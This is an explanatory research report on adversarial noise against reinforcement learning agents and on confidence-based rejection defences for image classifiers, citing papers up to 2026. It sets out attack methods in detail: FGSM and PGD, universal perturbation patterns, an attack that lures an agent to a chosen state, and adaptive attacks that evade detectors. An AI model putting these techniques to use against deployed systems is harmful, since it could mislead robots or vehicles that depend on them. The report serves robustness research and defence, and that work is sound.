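# Adversarial Noise in Reinforcement Learning and the Use of an Agent's Confidence as a Defence

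## What changes when the target of an adversarial example is an agent instead of an image classifier?

Adversarial noise is a small change to a machine learning model's input, chosen to make the model's output wrong. Researchers first studied it in image classifiers, where a change too faint for a person to notice can make the model mislabel an image. It also works against reinforcement learning agents, which are programs trained with rewards for good outcomes to make a series of decisions, such as when playing a video game or controlling a robot. Some defences for classifiers use the model's confidence, meaning how strongly its output favours one answer over the others. An agent's output contains a similar quantity, but whether it helps to defend the agent depends partly on how similar attacks on agents are to attacks on classifiers.

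### Attacking a classifier

An image classifier, today usually a neural network, takes the pixel values of an image x and computes a score z for each possible label. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The softmax function turns scores of 3, 1 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "fox" into probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The classifier answers "cat", and 0.84 is the usual measure of its confidence. That number is a rescaled score, and the formula doesn't guarantee that it equals the true chance that the answer is right.

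*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a network could be made to misclassify an image by a hardly perceptible perturbation, found by maximising the network's prediction error. The same perturbation could also fool a second network trained on different data. An input altered this way is called an adversarial example. To keep the alteration small, researchers set a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), and a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change. Under the max norm (ℓ∞), no pixel may change by more than ε, though all of them may change at once. The ℓ1 norm limits only the sum of the changes, so an attacker can concentrate the whole budget on a few pixels.

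The best-known recipe for finding such a perturbation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) adds to the image the perturbation

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, the number that training minimizes, θ is the network's parameters, and y is the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every pixel moves by the full ε. One pass of backpropagation, the routine that computes gradients during training, is enough to compute these changes.

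Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the success of such a crude method to the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks. If a linear unit has n inputs and its weights have average size m, moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by εmn. With 10,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.1 and ε of 0.007, the output shifts by 7, although no input has changed visibly. Random noise of the same size barely shifts the output, because its contributions tend to cancel. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used a much larger ε of 0.25, which still left the digits readable. One of their networks misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

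FGSM takes one step and assumes that the loss rises in a straight line. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write a step as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π pulls the result back inside the budget whenever a step has carried it out. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. From this they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. That is an empirical regularity in two sets of small images, and they acknowledged that isolated worse points could exist.

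### Agents and Markov decision processes

The standard model of a decision problem with many steps is the Markov decision process (MDP). In the definition that Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives, an MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each move, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities P(s, a, s′), the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The current state and action settle these chances completely, and earlier history adds nothing. The agent's aim is a large return, the discounted sum of rewards over an episode:

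G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, usually just under 1, makes later rewards count for less. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps ahead and 0.84 if it is 17 steps ahead.

A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In each state s, it gives an action distribution π(a|s), which assigns a probability to every available action a. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks for one or both of these functions. The deep Q-network (DQN) is a value-based method that estimates a Q-value for every action, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. Asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) are policy-based methods in which the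 network outputs the action distribution and the agent samples its action from it.

In many experiments, a policy network closely resembles an image classifier. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked agents that played Atari games from the last four screens, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. The network takes in these 28,224 numbers and outputs a weighting over a handful of joystick moves. The arithmetic behind the linear explanation applies to this network just as it does to any other.

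### From one step to many

The resemblance is exact in one special case. *Scope Loss for Imbalanced Classification and RL Exploration* (Burhani, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes classification as an MDP that lasts a single step. Each image is a starting state, the label the agent chooses is the action, the reward depends on whether the label is correct, and the episode ends. If the reward is 1 for the right label and 0 for any other, the Q-values equal the rewards and are known without any learning. If the agent also draws its label from the softmax output, its expected return is the probability it gives to the right label. A common loss for policy-based agents is −A log p, where p is the probability of the chosen action and A, the advantage, measures how much better that action is than the policy's average. This loss becomes cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and the usual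 J in FGSM, when A is fixed at 1 and p is the probability of the correct label.

Contextual bandits fall between a classifier and a full agent. The agent faces a series of situations and earns a reward for each choice, but, as Murphy notes, its choices do not affect which situation comes next. An advertising system that picks an advert for each web page is an example. *Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback* (2025) distinguishes these problems from classification by their lack of labels. The learner finds out whether its own choice was right, but is never shown what the right choice would have been.

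FGSM needs a label y for each input, but an MDP doesn't provide one. Huang and colleagues used the policy's preferred action as the label, assuming that a well-trained policy usually prefers the best action. A DQN agent simply takes the action with the highest Q-value, so almost every small change in the input leaves its output the same, and the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. They therefore passed the Q-values through a softmax when computing the attack, without changing how the agent played. Unlike an attack on a classifier that uses the true labels, this attack drives the agent away from its own preference, which is harmful only where that preference was sound.

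An attack on a classifier succeeds if it produces any wrong label, and the 0-or-1 reward is the same for all wrong labels. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argue that the success of an attack on an agent should instead be measured by how much reward it takes away. They give an example from Pong, a table-tennis game in which the agent moves a paddle up and down. A perturbation at step 84, when the ball was close, flipped the agent's move from up to down, and the paddle missed. A perturbation at step 25, when the ball was far away, did not affect the score. A single changed action can therefore lose the agent a point, even though an attack that changes a large share of its actions may hardly reduce its return.

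Unlike the images in a classifier's test set, an agent's observations are also correlated over time, and each action affects what the agent sees next. One bad action may put the agent in a situation it rarely met in training, where it may make more mistakes even without an adversary. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this compounding along trajectories as the recurring difference from supervised learning. The attacker can also pursue a new kind of goal, which is to steer the agent into a chosen state. Lin and colleagues' "enchanting attack" plans a series of actions leading to that state, then perturbs the observations one at a time to make the agent carry out the plan.

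An attacker targeting an agent must also choose when to attack. The attacker can perturb or leave alone each observation, so an episode of L steps has 2ᴸ possible schedules, or about 10³⁰ for only 100 steps. Huang and colleagues perturbed every observation. Lin and colleagues argued that constant interference is easier to detect, so they capped the number of perturbed steps. Finding the best schedule under the cap is a hard combinatorial problem, so they used a shortcut based on how strongly the agent prefers one action to another. An attacker can't use a classifier's confidence this way, because there is only one moment to attack.

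### What the attacker can alter

An agent exchanges information with its environment at several points in every step, and an attacker can interfere at each one. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four types of manipulation.

| Manipulation | What the attacker alters | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| State | The true condition of the environment | The observation, the reward and the next state |
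| Observation | What the agent sees | The agent's action, and through it the reward and the next state |
| Action | The action that reaches the environment | The reward and the next state |
| Reward | The reward the agent receives | What a learning agent learns; a finished policy acts as before |

Pushing a crate into a delivery robot's path is a state attack. Tampering with its camera feed so that a clear path looks blocked is an observation attack, and intercepting the command to its wheels is an action attack. In all three cases, McMahan and colleagues limit the attacker to a set of feasible changes, such as images that look like the true one. This set is a more general form of the perturbation budget.

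McMahan and colleagues also proved that an attacker facing a fixed policy is itself in an MDP. Its states record what has happened so far in the current step, its actions are the feasible manipulations, and its reward can be the agent's loss. When the sets of states, observations, actions and possible rewards are finite, ordinary planning methods find the best attack in polynomial time, which grows manageably with the size of the problem. But computing the best defence is NP-hard in general when observation attacks are allowed, which means that no efficient method is known and probably none exists. They could compute good defences efficiently in many cases, but only after ruling out observation attacks.

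Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) define the standard form of the observation attack in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. When the true state is s, the agent sees ν(s), which the adversary picks from a set B(s) of permitted neighbours of s. The agent draws its action from π(a|ν(s)), but the environment's next state depends on the true state s and that action. Their example is a car whose GPS position is slightly wrong. The car plans a route that is sensible from its reported position, but hits a wall because its actual position is different.

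An older line of work uses the word "robust" for a different problem. In a robust MDP, the transition probabilities are uncertain, and the goal is to find the policy with the best return under the worst transition probabilities in a given set. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) traces the model to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. In a small example from Grand-Clément, one action leads from the starting state to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise, and the other action reverses these probabilities. If p can be anything from 0 to 1, an agent that always picks the same action could land in the bad state every time, while an agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin reaches the good state half the time whatever p is. The agent knows which state it is in and is uncertain only about where its actions lead. An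 observation attack instead leaves the transition probabilities unchanged and misleads the agent about its current state.

Zhang and colleagues point out that robust MDPs suit changes in the environment itself, such as a robot arm that is heavier than in the simulator. A policy hardened against these changes may not resist attacks on its observations, or vice versa, and *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns against confusing the two problems. An observation attack is closer to a partially observable MDP, in which the agent sees only a noisy or incomplete version of the state. The agent faces this problem when the adversary's behaviour is fixed. If the adversary can adapt to the policy, the ordinary model no longer fits, because it assumes that the observation noise has fixed probabilities.

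The damage an attacker can do within the budget depends on what they know about the agent. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the policy network's architecture and parameters and can compute the gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks at least the parameters. Huang and colleagues studied two black-box versions. In the first, the attacker knows the training algorithm and the architecture but not the random starting weights. In the second, the attacker doesn't know the training algorithm either. In both, the attacker trains a separate policy on the same task, computes perturbations against it, and relies on them transferring to the target, as they do between classifiers.

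Researchers still use these attacks. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a software library and benchmark for testing agents, includes three attacks on observations, two of which are FGSM and a ten-step PGD, and measures the results by the agent's return. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, lists observation perturbations among the most extensively studied attacks on agents. Observation perturbations are also the attacks most similar to those on classifiers for which confidence-based defences exist. From here on, this report discusses observation attacks at test time, when training is over and the policy's parameters are fixed.

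## How has confidence been used to defend image classifiers, and how well has it held up?

The simplest way to defend a classifier with confidence is to reject any image whose largest softmax probability falls below a threshold. Rejecting an image does less harm than misclassifying it if a person or a backup system can take over. But an ordinarily trained network is often more confident about an adversarial image than about the original. For example, PGD keeps raising the loss after the network's answer has changed, which pushes the probability of a wrong label towards 1.

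In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) measured this effect on 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They calculated the AUROC, which here is the chance that a random clean image gets a higher confidence than a random attacked one, with 0.5 being no better than guessing. The AUROC was 0.370 when PGD could change each pixel by up to 2 of its 255 brightness levels, 0.105 when it could change them by up to 4, and 0.023 by up to 8. An AUROC of 0.023 means that the attacked image had the higher confidence about 98% of the time.

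A confidence threshold is useless against such images. In 2022, Pang, Zhang and colleagues attacked an ordinary network that classified 95.36 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly (*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*). Ten steps of PGD cut its accuracy to 0.22 per cent. They then rejected the images the network was least confident about, using a threshold that kept 95 per cent of the correctly classified ones, but accuracy on the remaining images was 0.18 per cent.

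### Why adversarial training changes the picture

Adversarial training means training a network on inputs perturbed to be as harmful as possible within the budget. In the version by Mądry and colleagues, the network's parameters θ should minimise

ρ(θ) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ δ of L(θ, x + Δ, y) ]

where L is the loss, Δ is the perturbation and δ is the largest perturbation allowed in training. In practice, PGD searches for the worst Δ for each training image, and the training algorithm then adjusts the network to lower the loss there. The resulting networks still make many mistakes under attack. Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*, argued that confidence can catch a good share of them, even when training has only partly succeeded.

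Their starting point is a common assumption about natural data, that images of different classes lie on or near separate surfaces in the space of all possible images. A good classifier would be confident near these surfaces and unsure elsewhere, so its confident regions for different classes would be far apart. Wu and colleagues turned this into a condition called (p, q, δ)-separation. Writing F(x)ᵧ for the probability that the network gives to label y, the condition is

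Pr₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ some x′ within δ of x has F(x′)ᵧ′ ≥ p for some wrong label y′ ] ≤ q

For example, if p is 0.9 and q is 0.05, at most 5 per cent of images have a nearby point where the network assigns a probability of 0.9 or more to a wrong label.

The proof that adversarial training encourages separation is short. Suppose an image does have such a point nearby. Probabilities sum to 1, so the correct label gets at most 1 − p there, and the cross-entropy loss is at least −log(1 − p). The worst loss around that image is therefore at least this large. If training has brought the average worst loss down to c, Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity with that average can be so large:

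Pr[confident wrong answer nearby] ≤ c / (−log(1 − p))

If c = 0.5, which is a mediocre result, the bound is 22 per cent for wrong answers with a confidence of 0.9, and 11 per cent at 0.99. For wrong answers of any confidence it is 72 per cent, because a wrong answer only implies that the correct label has a probability of at most one half. Wu and colleagues proved that the 72 per cent bound can't be improved without further assumptions. A half-successful training run may leave many wrong answers near the data, but few of them can have very high confidence.

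The guarantee depends on the average worst-case loss over all inputs. Training uses only a finite set of images, and PGD may miss the worst perturbation, so the measured loss can be too low. With a squared loss, the bound is c/p², which never falls below c however high the threshold. Separation also doesn't require the network to be confident when it is right, so a network that gave all ten labels a probability of 0.1 would fully satisfy the condition but be useless as a classifier. The argument also needs a correct label for every input, which an agent's environment doesn't supply.

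Wu and colleagues tested the condition on a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained with a δ of about 0.03 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, or roughly 8 of the 255 brightness levels. They searched around 300 test images for wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.9. They found such answers for 26 images, compared with 277 for an ordinarily trained version of the same network.

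### Rejecting low-confidence images

They next attacked 1,000 images that the adversarially trained network classified correctly, using a method designed to beat a confidence threshold. The attack raised the probability of each wrong label as far as it could, and they kept the most confident wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of images for which the attack produced a wrong answer that the threshold accepted.

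| Attack radius | No rejection | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.95 | Threshold 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 11 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| 0.015 | 14 | 5.4 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| 0.020 | 21.7 | 14.7 | 9 | 3.8 |
| 0.030 | 34.7 | 29.7 | 26.8 | 16.0 |

At small radii the threshold removed nearly all the errors, but a threshold of 0.90 also rejected 10 to 13 per cent of the clean images, and one of 0.99 rejected about a quarter. Near the radius used in training, confidence was much less useful. For the ordinary network it was almost useless even at a radius of 0.010, where a threshold of 0.99 lowered the attack's success rate only from 99.3 to 98.9 per cent.

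Wu and colleagues suggested two reasons for the failure near 0.03. PGD may not search such a large region well enough during training to find all the confident errors. The region is also large enough to contain images close to random noise, and requiring the correct label on all of them may be too strict. They proposed requiring correct answers only within a radius of about 0.01, and low confidence outside it.

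### Highly Confident Near Neighbor

Rejection leaves the image without a label. Wu and colleagues also tried to recover the right one, with a method called Highly Confident Near Neighbor (HCNN). If an attack has pushed an image into a region of low confidence, a more confident point nearby may still have the correct label. Given an input x, HCNN looks for

z* = argmax over z within ξ of x of ( maxₗ F(z)ₗ − λ|z − x| )

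where ξ is the search radius and λ sets a penalty for moving far from x. The procedure has three steps:

1. For each label l, start from x and use gradient steps to find the point within ξ that maximises F(z)ₗ − λ|z − x|.
2. Compare the results for all the labels and keep the point with the highest score.
3. Run the network on that point and return its answer.

In the first step, the defender runs an adversarial attack towards each label in turn, assuming that the classifier is easiest to make confident in the correct one. If the attacker has already moved the image by η, a search that moves it by up to ξ can end as far as η + ξ from the original, so the argument only applies when η + ξ ≤ δ. With δ at 0.03, a defender who expects attacks of 0.015 can search no further than 0.015.

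Separation limits the number of confident wrong points, but the search also needs a confident correct point within reach. Wu and colleagues proved that if every attacked version of an image has such a point within reach, and no wrong label reaches the same confidence in the larger region, then the most confident point has the correct label. They had no proof that adversarial training provides such points. The gradient search may also miss the most confident point, so HCNN doesn't certify its answer for a particular image, whereas randomised smoothing can.

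The experiment used the version with λ = 0, called Most Confident Neighbor. Wu and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified images towards each of the nine wrong labels, which gave 9,000 perturbed images. With η and ξ both at 0.010, the attack changed the network's answer on 352 of them. The search restored the correct label for 94 of these but made 27 correct answers wrong, so errors fell by about a fifth, from 352 to 285. At 0.015, they fell from 469 to 375.

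Wu and colleagues stress that the correct label was one of the two with the highest confidence in about 99 per cent of cases. However, most of those images had never lost their correct label. Among the 352 that had, the correct label was in the top two 86 per cent of the time. A classifier must also give a single answer, so having the correct label in the top two does not guarantee a correct classification.

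The attack in this experiment maximised the original network's confidence in a wrong label but did not account for the search, so an attack that did might be more successful. Wu and colleagues recognised the related danger of gradient masking, where a defence makes the gradient uninformative but adversarial images still exist. Their high-confidence attacks were meant to reduce this risk, but those attacks don't show how well HCNN would withstand one designed against it.

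### Correcting the confidence score

Pang and colleagues kept rejection but tried to improve the score. The ideal score would be the probability that the network gives to the correct label, which they call true confidence. If the network's largest probability is above one half, true confidence is above one half when the answer is right and below it when the answer is wrong. But computing true confidence requires the correct label, which is not available when the classifier is in use.

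They therefore trained a small additional network, A(x), to estimate the ratio of true confidence to ordinary confidence. Multiplying ordinary confidence by A(x) gives the "rectified confidence". Suppose A(x) is within ξ/2 of the true ratio, where ξ is now an error and not a search radius, and ordinary confidence is above 1/(2 − ξ). For a right answer the true ratio is 1, so rectified confidence is at least (1 − ξ/2) times ordinary confidence, which is more than one half. Similar arithmetic shows that it is below one half for every wrong answer. With ξ at 0.1, the rule works for any image whose ordinary confidence is above about 0.53.

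This theorem relies on A(x) being accurate, but an attacker can look for images on which it is not, and nobody can check its accuracy on a new image without the label. The measured gains were small. On an adversarially trained network, accuracy was 53.58 per cent after ten steps of PGD, and rejecting images by ordinary confidence raised it to 57.23 per cent. In a separate test with a longer attack, accuracy was 57.30 per cent with ordinary confidence and 58.21 per cent with rectified confidence.

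Pang and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Rectified confidence still outperformed the other methods they tried. An attack needed a max-norm perturbation about 2.6 times as large to fool both the classifier and the rejection score as to fool the classifier alone. This figure somewhat overstates the protection, because they counted an attack as successful only if its score exceeded the median score in the training set. A threshold that kept 95 per cent of correct answers would be easier to pass.

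### Attackers who know about the defence

By then, researchers had good reason to distrust defences tested only against attackers who didn't know about them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors from seven papers. Some used a second neural network to recognise adversarial images, and others relied on statistical tests or on blurring the input. An attacker who knew about the detector could evade it in every case. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

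Testing a detector only against adversaries who do not know about it can be misleading. One of these detectors caught 98.5 per cent of such attacks on MNIST. When Carlini and Wagner attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked, they succeeded every time, with an average perturbation only about 10 per cent larger.

Later work found the same pattern in other kinds of defence. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) cites Athalye and colleagues (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020) as evidence that strong adaptive attacks have broken most proposed defences. Adversarial training is the main exception, and the confidence methods that still have some value are built on it.

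Chen and colleagues, three of whom had worked on HCNN, also retested the confidence methods. They counted a test image as a success if the classifier accepted and correctly labelled the clean version, and either rejected or correctly labelled every attacked version they could find. At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training with an ordinary confidence threshold succeeded on 50.0 per cent of images and Pang and colleagues' method succeeded on 48.8 per cent, so the small advantage of Pang and colleagues' method had disappeared.

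A method by Stutz and colleagues (2020) did much worse, with a success rate of 27.7 per cent. Its original evaluation had used a weaker attack. The method trains the network to be less certain about perturbed images, which is similar to what Wu and colleagues had proposed for large perturbations. It also rejected images far too readily. Its success rate fell to zero when Chen and colleagues counted it as a failure if the method rejected an image changed by no more than a twentieth of the perturbation budget. An attacker who can trigger rejections at will can still do damage, for example by making a self-driving car unable to read a speed limit sign.

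Chen and colleagues' own defence also searches around each input, but for a different purpose from HCNN's. It runs a short PGD attack within a small radius and rejects the input if the label changes. This raised the success rate to 56.7 per cent under attacks designed against it. At twice the budget, the rate was only 17.1 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the ordinary threshold.

### Confidence-based rejection in 2026

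Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, compared several forms of adversarial training by how well the trained networks abstain when they are likely to be wrong. They attacked CIFAR-10 images using AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. When the permitted risk of error was 5 per cent, networks trained with three strong methods could still answer only 18, 23 and 26 per cent of the attacked images.

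Those networks were right on only 50 to 55 per cent of attacked images, so even a perfect confidence score would have accepted little more than half of their answers. Sournac and colleagues go too far when they conclude that uncertainty "no longer separates" right answers from wrong ones. Their main measure, AUGRC, is the share of images that are both accepted and wrong, averaged over all thresholds. For one of the three methods it was 13.0 per cent, whereas a perfect ordering at the same accuracy would give 11.3 per cent and a random one 23.8. So confidence still ranks most answers sensibly, and the trouble seems to come from a minority of very confident errors that pass even a strict threshold.

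Better accuracy under attack did not reliably bring a better ranking. One newer training method raised average accuracy over clean and attacked images from 68.05 to 69.90 per cent, but its AUGRC worsened from 7.85 to 8.00. Sournac and colleagues instead train the network to keep both its label and its estimate of the available evidence stable under attack. Their method achieved an average accuracy of 71.84 per cent and an AUGRC of 6.52, compared with 70.29 per cent and 7.68 for the best earlier method. The attacks in these main tests targeted the label, not the rejection score, so an adaptive attacker could probably do more damage.

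Other researchers are adding further signals to confidence. *Learning to Verify* (2026), a study of attack detectors, argues for this approach, and Kalita and Singh tested one such signal in detail. They altered each image in six mild ways, such as a small rotation or a slight blur, and scored how far the label and the confidence stayed the same. This score was worse than confidence alone at spotting ordinary mistakes on clean images. A label can flip only if the gap between the top two scores is at most √2 times the size of the change in the scores, and the network's original output already shows that gap.

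Confidence is misleading against PGD, with an AUROC of 0.37 at a budget of 2/255, whereas the consistency score reached 0.83. Kalita and Singh then tested attacks that also aimed for consistency. At 4/255, giving this goal a heavy weight made the attacked images look more stable than clean ones, but the attack then changed only 6 per cent of the network's answers, down from 98 per cent. With a lighter weight, it still changed 70 per cent of answers, and detection weakened to an AUROC of 0.67. They did not try stronger adaptive attacks.

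### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

These defences all add something to a network trained on labels. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, changed the training instead. They used the one-step version of classification described earlier, but made the network pick about half its labels at random during training. The policy-gradient update, which makes rewarded labels more likely, then amounts to the usual cross-entropy update applied only when the guess is right. This update is noisy, and training took 2,000 passes through the data instead of 100.

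On CIFAR-10, the resulting six-layer network had a clean accuracy of 88.50 per cent, compared with 90.74 per cent for the same network with ordinary training. The table gives the accuracy of both networks under attack, in per cent. The settings differ between attacks, so the useful comparison is between the two networks in each row.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Policy-gradient training |
|---|---|---|
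| PGD, using the network's own gradients | 5.00 | 55.77 |
| APGD-CE, a stronger gradient attack from AutoAttack | 15.42 | 16.71 |
| Square Attack, which uses no gradients | 11.6 | 11.96 |
| PGD images made on the ordinary network | 5.81 | 8.29 |

The large improvement under PGD disappears in all the other rows. Zou and colleagues attribute the improvement to the shape of the loss around each image. On the ordinary network, successive PGD steps pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. On the policy-gradient network, the similarity was about −0.2, so the steps partly cancelled out, and the gradients were also about a sixth as large. PGD therefore reached its step limit without getting far enough.

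The last row shows that PGD images made on the ordinary network cut the policy-gradient network's accuracy to 8.29 per cent. In the same set of tests, images made with the policy-gradient network's own gradients left it at 48.84 per cent. PGD using those gradients had failed to find damaging perturbations that existed for most images, which is typical of gradient masking. An attacker could get these perturbations by training an ordinary network on the same data.

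It also weakens the finding about confidence. Under attack, the policy-gradient network spread its probability more evenly over the labels, even when it was wrong. Zou and colleagues attribute this to the same small and unstable gradients, which keep the attack from raising the probability of a wrong label. If so, the low confidence partly reflects PGD's limitations, and a better search might find confident errors that PGD missed.

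Combining policy-gradient training with adversarial training gave a more reliable result. Accuracy under APGD-CE was 36.27 per cent, compared with 24.87 per cent for adversarial training alone, and accuracy on adversarial images made using the ordinary network rose to 30.88 per cent. Under Square Attack, the combination reached 32.41 per cent and adversarial training alone reached 19.55 per cent. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking can't explain that difference.

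## What does adversarial noise do to a trained policy?

Small, well-chosen changes to what an agent observes can remove nearly all of its return, often at sizes where random noise has almost no effect. How much return the agent loses depends on how far ahead the attacker plans and whether the agent can recover from a wrong action.

### Perturbing every frame

The first tests used FGSM, an attack on classifiers, against agents. Huang and colleagues applied it to every frame of four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained agents for each game with DQN, A3C and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a policy-based method that limits how much the policy can change in one update. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and changing each by at most 0.001 (a max-norm budget) often cut the score by half or more.

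One brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image is about 0.004, so a change of 0.001 is lost to rounding when the frame is saved in that format. An attacker limited to changes this small would have to alter the pixel values just before they enter the network.

Huang and colleagues gave their ℓ1 attack the same total budget. When ε is 0.001, that budget is 0.001 × 28,224, or about 28, which is enough to turn 28 black pixels white. In one Pong example, the attack drew a fake ball below the real one and the agent missed the point. For a given ε, these concentrated attacks lowered scores the most, though a person could see them.

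Agents trained with all three methods were vulnerable, DQN agents most of all. Lin and colleagues likewise found DQN more vulnerable than A3C in most of their games, though not in Pong. Huang and colleagues also tested perturbations computed on a different policy from the one attacked. These did less damage than perturbations computed on the target itself, and less still when the two policies were trained with different algorithms. In most games they still lowered the score substantially, so keeping the network's parameters secret offers limited protection.

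In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) compared FGSM with random noise. Their agent, trained with A3C, played Pong from 42-by-42-pixel frames. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel did little harm, but noise of up to 0.05 did a lot. FGSM succeeded at far smaller sizes, and most of their tests used 0.001.

They also found that perturbing one frame in ten and leaving the others clean had little effect. But computing a perturbation on every tenth frame and reusing it on the frames in between worked as well as computing a new one for every frame.

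### One pattern for every frame

Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, took this reuse to its limit. They computed one pattern in advance and added it to everything the agent saw. Such a pattern is a universal adversarial perturbation, and their method builds it in three steps:

1. Record one episode of the agent playing, and keep the states in which it most strongly prefers some actions to others.
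2. Go through these states. Wherever the current pattern fails to change the agent's action, find the smallest extra change that does and add it to the pattern.
3. Trim the pattern to the budget, and repeat until it changes the action in 95 per cent of the saved states or the permitted number of passes runs out.

For a DQN agent playing Pong, computing the pattern took between about half a minute and two and a half minutes. Adding the finished pattern to a frame took 0.027 milliseconds and FGSM took 1.3 to 2.1 milliseconds, both well within the 17 milliseconds between Atari frames. But FGSM is harder to use in practice because the agent's input combines the last four frames, and FGSM calculates a change to all four together. Three of them are already in the agent's memory by then, so the attacker would have to rewrite that memory, whereas a precomputed pattern can be added to each frame as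 it arrives.

Tekgul and colleagues attacked agents trained with DQN, PPO and advantage actor-critic (A2C), a close relative of A3C, on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. Random noise of up to 0.01 did not significantly reduce the return in any of the nine combinations of agent and game. At 0.004, a universal attack with a separate pattern for each of the four frames cut the return by more than half in all nine. At 0.01, the universal attacks removed all or nearly all of the return, except against the PPO agent on Freeway. The DQN agent's score fell from 21 to −21 in Pong, the worst score possible, and from 34 to about 2 in Freeway. Some defences that had restored the score under FGSM failed against these patterns.

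A single pattern can do this partly because the frames of an Atari game look much alike. Tekgul and colleagues also tested a simpler universal attack, which averages the gradients from the first part of an episode. It worked about as well as their other universal attacks on the games, but it fooled a classifier on at most 30 per cent of images from ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs. The method that builds up the pattern state by state had reached 78 per cent in earlier work.

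Two simulated walking robots were harder to attack, and the attack needed a budget of about 0.2. Tekgul and colleagues say this is because they perturbed the observation to lower the agent's estimate of how good its situation was, which doesn't necessarily change its action.

### Luring an agent to a chosen state

These attacks push the agent away from its preferred action without steering it towards a particular state. The enchanting attack of Lin and colleagues lures the agent to a chosen state, which requires predicting where actions lead. To do this, they trained a video prediction model that generates future frames from recent ones and a series of actions.

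The attack samples 2,000 action sequences and keeps the 400 whose predicted final frame is closest to the target. It samples new sequences around those and repeats this for a few rounds, then picks the best one. It perturbs the current observation to make the agent take the first action in that sequence. After each step it plans again from the agent's new state, so the attack can still succeed if one perturbation fails.

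The attack tried to steer the agent to target states that it could reach through random actions, and it succeeded if the final screen resembled the target screen. In three of five games, it succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time when the target was fewer than 40 steps away. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the predicted frames were less accurate. The result is good evidence that an attacker can steer an agent, but weaker evidence that an attacker could bring about a particular disaster, which might be much harder to reach than these targets.

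### Adversaries that learn

An attacker can also learn from experience which perturbations reduce the return. If the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker's problem is an MDP, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the attacker. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, the adversary is a neural network that receives the true state and outputs a perturbation, which the method clips to the budget. When the agent receives a reward r, the adversary receives −r. Training the adversary requires running the agent many times, but not access to the agent's gradients or parameters.

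The same paper includes a small grid world that shows why planning helps. The agent earns 1 for reaching a target and loses 1 whenever it enters a trap. The adversary can only report that the agent is in a neighbouring cell. Without interference the agent always reaches the target, but the best adversary makes it walk into a trap repeatedly.

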